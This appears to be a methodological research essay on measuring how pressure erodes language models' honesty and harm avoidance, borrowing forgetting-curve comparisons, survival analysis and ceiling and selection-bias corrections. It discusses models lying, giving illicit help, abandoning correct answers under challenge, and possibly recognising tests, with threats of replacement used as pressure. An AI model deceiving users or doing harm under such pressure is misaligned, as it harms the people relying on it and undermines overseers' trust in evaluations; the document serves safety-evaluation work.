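Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people forget well-learned material more slowly, and their comparisons have the same problem of different starting points. In 1983 Slamecka and McElree taught people verbal material to one of two levels and tested them after delays of up to five days. Scores fell by about the same amount in both groups, and the researchers concluded that the rate of forgetting doesn't depend on how well people learned the material.

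*Evaluating Forgetting Curves* (Loftus, 1985) objected with an example from physics. Two chunks of the same radioactive material weigh 20 and 10 units. After 0.69 days the large chunk weighs 10 units, and from then on it decays exactly as the small one did from the start, so both take the same time to fall from 10 units to 5. Yet the large chunk loses 12.6 units in the first day and the small one loses 6.3, which makes the large one seem to decay twice as fast.

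Loftus therefore proposed comparing how long each group's memory takes to fall between the same two scores. In a 1929 study by Krueger, people practised a list for 1.5 times or twice as many trials as they needed to master it. Recall fell from 4.65 items to 2.05 in 3.0 days in the first group and 4.1 days in the second. Loftus found the same pattern in four other studies, including one of Slamecka and McElree's own experiments, and concluded that people forget well-learned material more slowly.

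*Analyzing the Empirical Course of Forgetting* (Wixted, 1990) explains why this comparison avoids the scaling problem. Rescaling the scores moves a forgetting curve up or down but not sideways, so it can't change the number of days between two scores. Wixted also distinguishes four quantities that researchers had all called the rate of forgetting: absolute loss per day, proportional loss per day, days per absolute loss, and days per proportional loss. For one pair of invented curves, a higher degree of learning makes forgetting faster by absolute loss per day, slower by days per absolute loss, and no different by the two proportional measures. Wixted regards these results as compatible because they describe different properties of the curves. The different measures of erosion also describe different properties, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

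Researchers still disagree about which scale to use. Rivera-Lares, Baddeley and Della Sala (2024), in *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, argue for counting the items lost rather than the percentage lost, because losing two items is a 25% loss for someone who learned eight and a 50% loss for someone who learned four. They played short piano clips to students once or twice, tested recognition up to 24 hours later, and found no evidence that a second hearing changed the rate of forgetting. But their statistical model measured losses in log odds rather than item counts. The result is also imprecise. In the first experiment, the log odds of recognising a clip fell by about 1 over 24 hours in one group, and the 95% interval for the difference between the groups ran from −0.31 to 0.84.

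The sideways comparison can also test a theory. Loftus and Bamber (1990), in *Learning-Forgetting Independence, Unidimensional Memory Models, and Feature Models*, show that if a single quantity determines the state of a memory, the forgetting curve for well-learned material must be the curve for less well-learned material shifted sideways. If the state has several dimensions, forgetting can follow different paths, and the curves need not match in this way. A similar single-quantity theory about language models would be that pressure reduces one safety margin, which refusal training has made larger for harm. If a sideways shift did not make the curves for lying and harm match, that theory would be wrong. A match would not prove it, since two separate dispositions could happen to respond to pressure in the same way.

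Both forgetting curves come from the same memory test, but lying and harm rates come from different tests. Loftus assumed that equal scores mean equal states of memory, and warned that this would be implausible if one group had learned by forming images and the other by rote. The design removes the need to choose a scale for the rates, but it still assumes that a 30% lying rate and a 30% harm rate reflect equally weakened dispositions, which is even less certain than Loftus's assumption.

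### Pressure levels, run numbers and matched scenarios

Each pressure level has to be comparable across the lying tasks and the harm tasks. A tester could add the same paragraph to both, such as a threat to replace the agent, though the threat may matter more in one kind of task than in the other.

Both rates also have to rise with pressure, but Claude Opus 5's deception rate did not rise when Xu and colleagues added inducements. If a rate rises and then falls, it may equal 30% at two pressure levels or never reach 50%.

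The test needs enough levels to reach failure. In the example above, a tester who stops at level 3 learns only that harm takes more than 3 units to reach 30%. Higher levels may require threats that no real deployment would contain, and the model may then recognise the situation as a test.

Precision is another difficulty. The psychologist Richard Bogartz objected that memory experiments measure scores at fixed delays, so they don't directly estimate the error in the delay needed to reach a given score. Loftus and Bamber accepted this criticism and noted that Bogartz's own statistical method could be used to test whether curves are parallel. Testers of language models can fit a curve to the results at all pressure levels and calculate the uncertainty from the fit.

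The error is largest near the ceiling, where the curve is nearly flat. With 200 independent runs, the standard error in the harm rate corresponds to about 0.9 units of pressure at a level where the rate is 1%, and about 0.2 units where it is 40%. Even in the middle of the scale, 200 runs at each of the levels that give 30% and 50% would leave a 95% margin of about 0.7 units on the difference between lying and harm, which is too wide to distinguish 1.06 units from 1.6. With 2,000 runs at each level, the margin would shrink to about 0.2.

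The lying and harm scenarios should match in severity and explicitness. If the lies exaggerate a product's battery life and the harmful actions endanger a patient, a later rise in the harm rate may only reflect the higher stakes. If the harmful option is labelled as harmful but the false statement is not labelled as false, the difference may come from the labels.

The comparison also depends on how much the prompts vary. *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (2025) points out that a forgetting curve depends on how the strengths of individual memories are distributed around the threshold for recall, so it doesn't show how fast each memory fades. The same problem may apply to prompts. Suppose each prompt fails once pressure passes that prompt's own threshold, and the thresholds have a standard deviation of 2 units for lying and 1 for harm. The lying rate then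 rises from 30% to 50% over 1.05 units of pressure, and the harm rate does so over 0.52. Harm avoidance seems to weaken twice as fast, but only because the harm prompts have more similar thresholds.

### When pressure can only be ranked

Days have a fixed length, but testers often know only the order of their pressure levels, such as a hint, a request, an order, and an order with a threat. Nobody knows whether the step from a hint to a request is as large as the step from a request to an order, so testers who avoid choosing a scale for failure rates still need one for pressure.

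Bogartz raised a similar problem about time. According to Wixted, Bogartz re-spaced delays of 3, 9, 18 and 27 seconds as 1, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.1 units of psychological time, and the data then fitted a model in which the proportional rate of forgetting did not depend on learning. Wixted used other spacings to fit three other models to the same data, and these had different implications for forgetting.

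If the levels are only ranked, a tester can still say that harm rises later than lying, meaning that it needs a higher level to reach 30%. The tester usually can't say that harm rises more slowly, because if both rates rise steadily and harm stays below lying at every level, some spacing of the levels will make the two curves parallel.

One behaviour's rate rises faster than the other's on every spacing of the pressure levels only if the slower behaviour's range of levels contains the faster one's. This is the containment rule applied to pressure. For example, if lying rises from 30% to 50% between levels 1 and 6, and harm does so between levels 3 and 5, harm rises faster on any spacing. For lying to rise faster on every spacing, harm would have to reach 30% no later than lying, which is unlikely after refusal training.

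Some kinds of pressure can be measured in units, such as the size of a bonus or the number of times a user repeats a request. The units give the levels a definite spacing, although the tenth request may add much less pressure than the second.

### Turns until the first lie or harmful act

In a long conversation, the tester can record the turn at which the model first lies or first does harm. Some conversations end without a failure. Statisticians call these censored, and survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study time until death or relapse, can include them without guessing whether the model would have failed later.

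The central quantity is the hazard h(t), which is the chance that a conversation fails at turn t if it has not failed before. The share of conversations that survive past turn t is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates each hazard by dividing the number of conversations that fail at that turn by the number still at risk. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses it to compare models that handle images and text over dialogues of up to ten turns. A conversation fails at the first turn with a safety score below 2, on a scale from −3 to 3. On some sets of dialogues, more than half of the conversations failed within ten turns for models without the paper's safety training, while models with the training lasted longer. The cutoff is also a choice of scale, but the paper reports that the trained models last longer at other cutoffs too.

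A hazard ratio is the factor by which pressure multiplies the hazard. The Cox model, a standard way to estimate it, assumes that this factor is the same at every turn. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a Cox model to study how many attack strategies an agent resists before it gives illicit help. The model gives each harmful goal its own baseline hazard, so easy and hard goals can start at different levels of risk. A study of lying and harm could likewise give each scenario its own baseline.

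The assumption of a constant factor can fail. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) asked nine models questions and followed each correct answer with up to eight challenges, such as appeals to emotion or expert opinion. They recorded when the model first abandoned the correct answer, which need not be a lie. The factor changed over time for some measures of how far the conversation had drifted. Accelerated failure time models, which assume that a condition stretches or shrinks the time to failure, predicted survival better than Cox models, with an average error score of about 0.18 compared with 0.34. Accelerated failure time models are close to Loftus's approach because they compare times instead of risks.

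*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) shows how much the timing of failures can differ between models. In a version of the marshmallow test, agents could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Some models failed mostly at the start, others failed both early and late, and a few rarely failed. A single hazard ratio between an early-failing and a late-failing model would hide that difference. Agents took the reward early in 14,025 of the 84,540 runs, or 16.6% (the paper gives 17.6%). Because most runs never failed, the full set has no median time to failure.

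Bogdanov and colleagues also report the average number of steps an agent waited, up to the limit of 20. This avoids the problem of a missing median, but the average can't exceed 20. Suppose pressure doubles the hazard of lying from 4% to 8% per turn and quadruples the hazard of harm from 0.1% to 0.4%. Over 20 turns, the average time before failure falls by 3.8 turns for lying and by only 0.55 for harm. Lying therefore shows more erosion by average time, even though harm has the larger hazard ratio. Survival analysis shows when failures happen and makes better use of conversations without a failure, but it doesn't remove the problem of different starting rates.

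Changes in the hazard over time are also hard to interpret. If half of all conversations have a 20% chance of failing at each turn and the other half have a 1% chance, the average hazard falls from 10.5% at the first turn to 3.0% at the eleventh. It falls because most of the risky conversations have already failed, not because any of them became safer. Li and colleagues found that accumulated drift was associated with a lower risk of failure, and suggest that models adapt. This kind of selection could explain part of that result.

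A study of both lying and harm should continue each conversation after the first lie, because otherwise it will miss any harmful act that comes later. It also shouldn't treat conversations that end in a refusal as ordinary censored data. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that censored conversations would have gone on to fail as often as the rest, which is unlikely when the model has just refused to continue.

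### Getting harm tests off the ceiling

The simplest way to raise a low harm rate is to use milder or less overt scenarios, like those in *MemeEconomy*. But the test may then measure poor judgment instead of willingness to do harm, because a model can fail by missing a hidden danger. A tester should check separately that the model recognises the danger. If only the harm tasks are made subtler, they will also no longer be as explicit as the lying tasks.

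Running each prompt many times gives a better estimate of its failure rate without changing the tasks, though scores stay near the ceiling. At a harm rate of 0.1%, ten thousand runs should produce about ten failures, enough to distinguish that rate from 1%.

Counting a prompt as failed if any of ten runs fails raises the harm rate, but it can push the lying rate close to 100%. If every prompt has the same rate and the runs are independent, harm rates of 1% and 4% become 9.6% and 33.5%, while lying rates of 30% and 50% become 97.2% and 99.9%. The increase in harm grows from 3 points to 24, and the increase in lying shrinks from 20 points to less than 3, although the model's behaviour has not changed.

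When a model chooses between two short answers, the tester can read the probability of the harmful one directly, as Reblitz-Richardson did, instead of waiting for the model to choose it. A single prompt is then enough to detect a rise from 0.01% to 0.1%. But this requires access to the model's token probabilities, and a small shift in log odds on a forced choice may have little to do with what an agent does after reasoning at length. Comparing such shifts between lying and harm still depends on the choice of scale.

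### Prompts chosen because they failed once

Testers might also try to avoid the ceiling by keeping only the harm prompts that produced a failure in the neutral condition. Some of those failures happened by chance, so the same prompts will produce fewer failures when testers run them again. This regression to the mean can hide an effect of pressure or make it appear reversed.

Suppose there are 1,000 harm prompts, each with a true neutral rate of 1%. The tester runs each one ten times and keeps those that failed at least once, which is about 96 prompts. In those runs, the chosen prompts failed 10.5% of the time. Their true rate under pressure is 4%, so pressure seems to have cut harm by more than half when it quadrupled it. The same procedure barely changes the measured rate for lying prompts with a true neutral rate of 30%, because about 97% of them would pass the filter, and their measured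 neutral rate would be 30.9%.

To fix this, the tester can choose prompts using one set of neutral runs and estimate their neutral rate from new runs. If the prompts truly differ, the chosen ones will still have a higher rate than the rest, and the estimate will be unbiased for them but not for harm prompts in general. The tester can also choose prompts by their content before running any model.

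Selection can affect honesty tests too. Li and colleagues kept only conversations in which the first answer was correct. A model that gets a question right 60% of the time by guessing will sometimes pass this filter and later change its answer, even if the challenge had no effect. Asking each question several times beforehand and including a neutral follow-up for comparison would help separate these cases from real effects of pressure.

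### What to report

A study that compares the erosion of honesty and harm avoidance should report

- all four failure rates, with the rates at every other pressure level it tested
- the counts behind each rate, including the number of different prompts and the runs that the grader could not classify
- a 95% interval for each rate and for the difference between the two behaviours on the main measure
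- the main measure and the reason for choosing it, both written down before data collection
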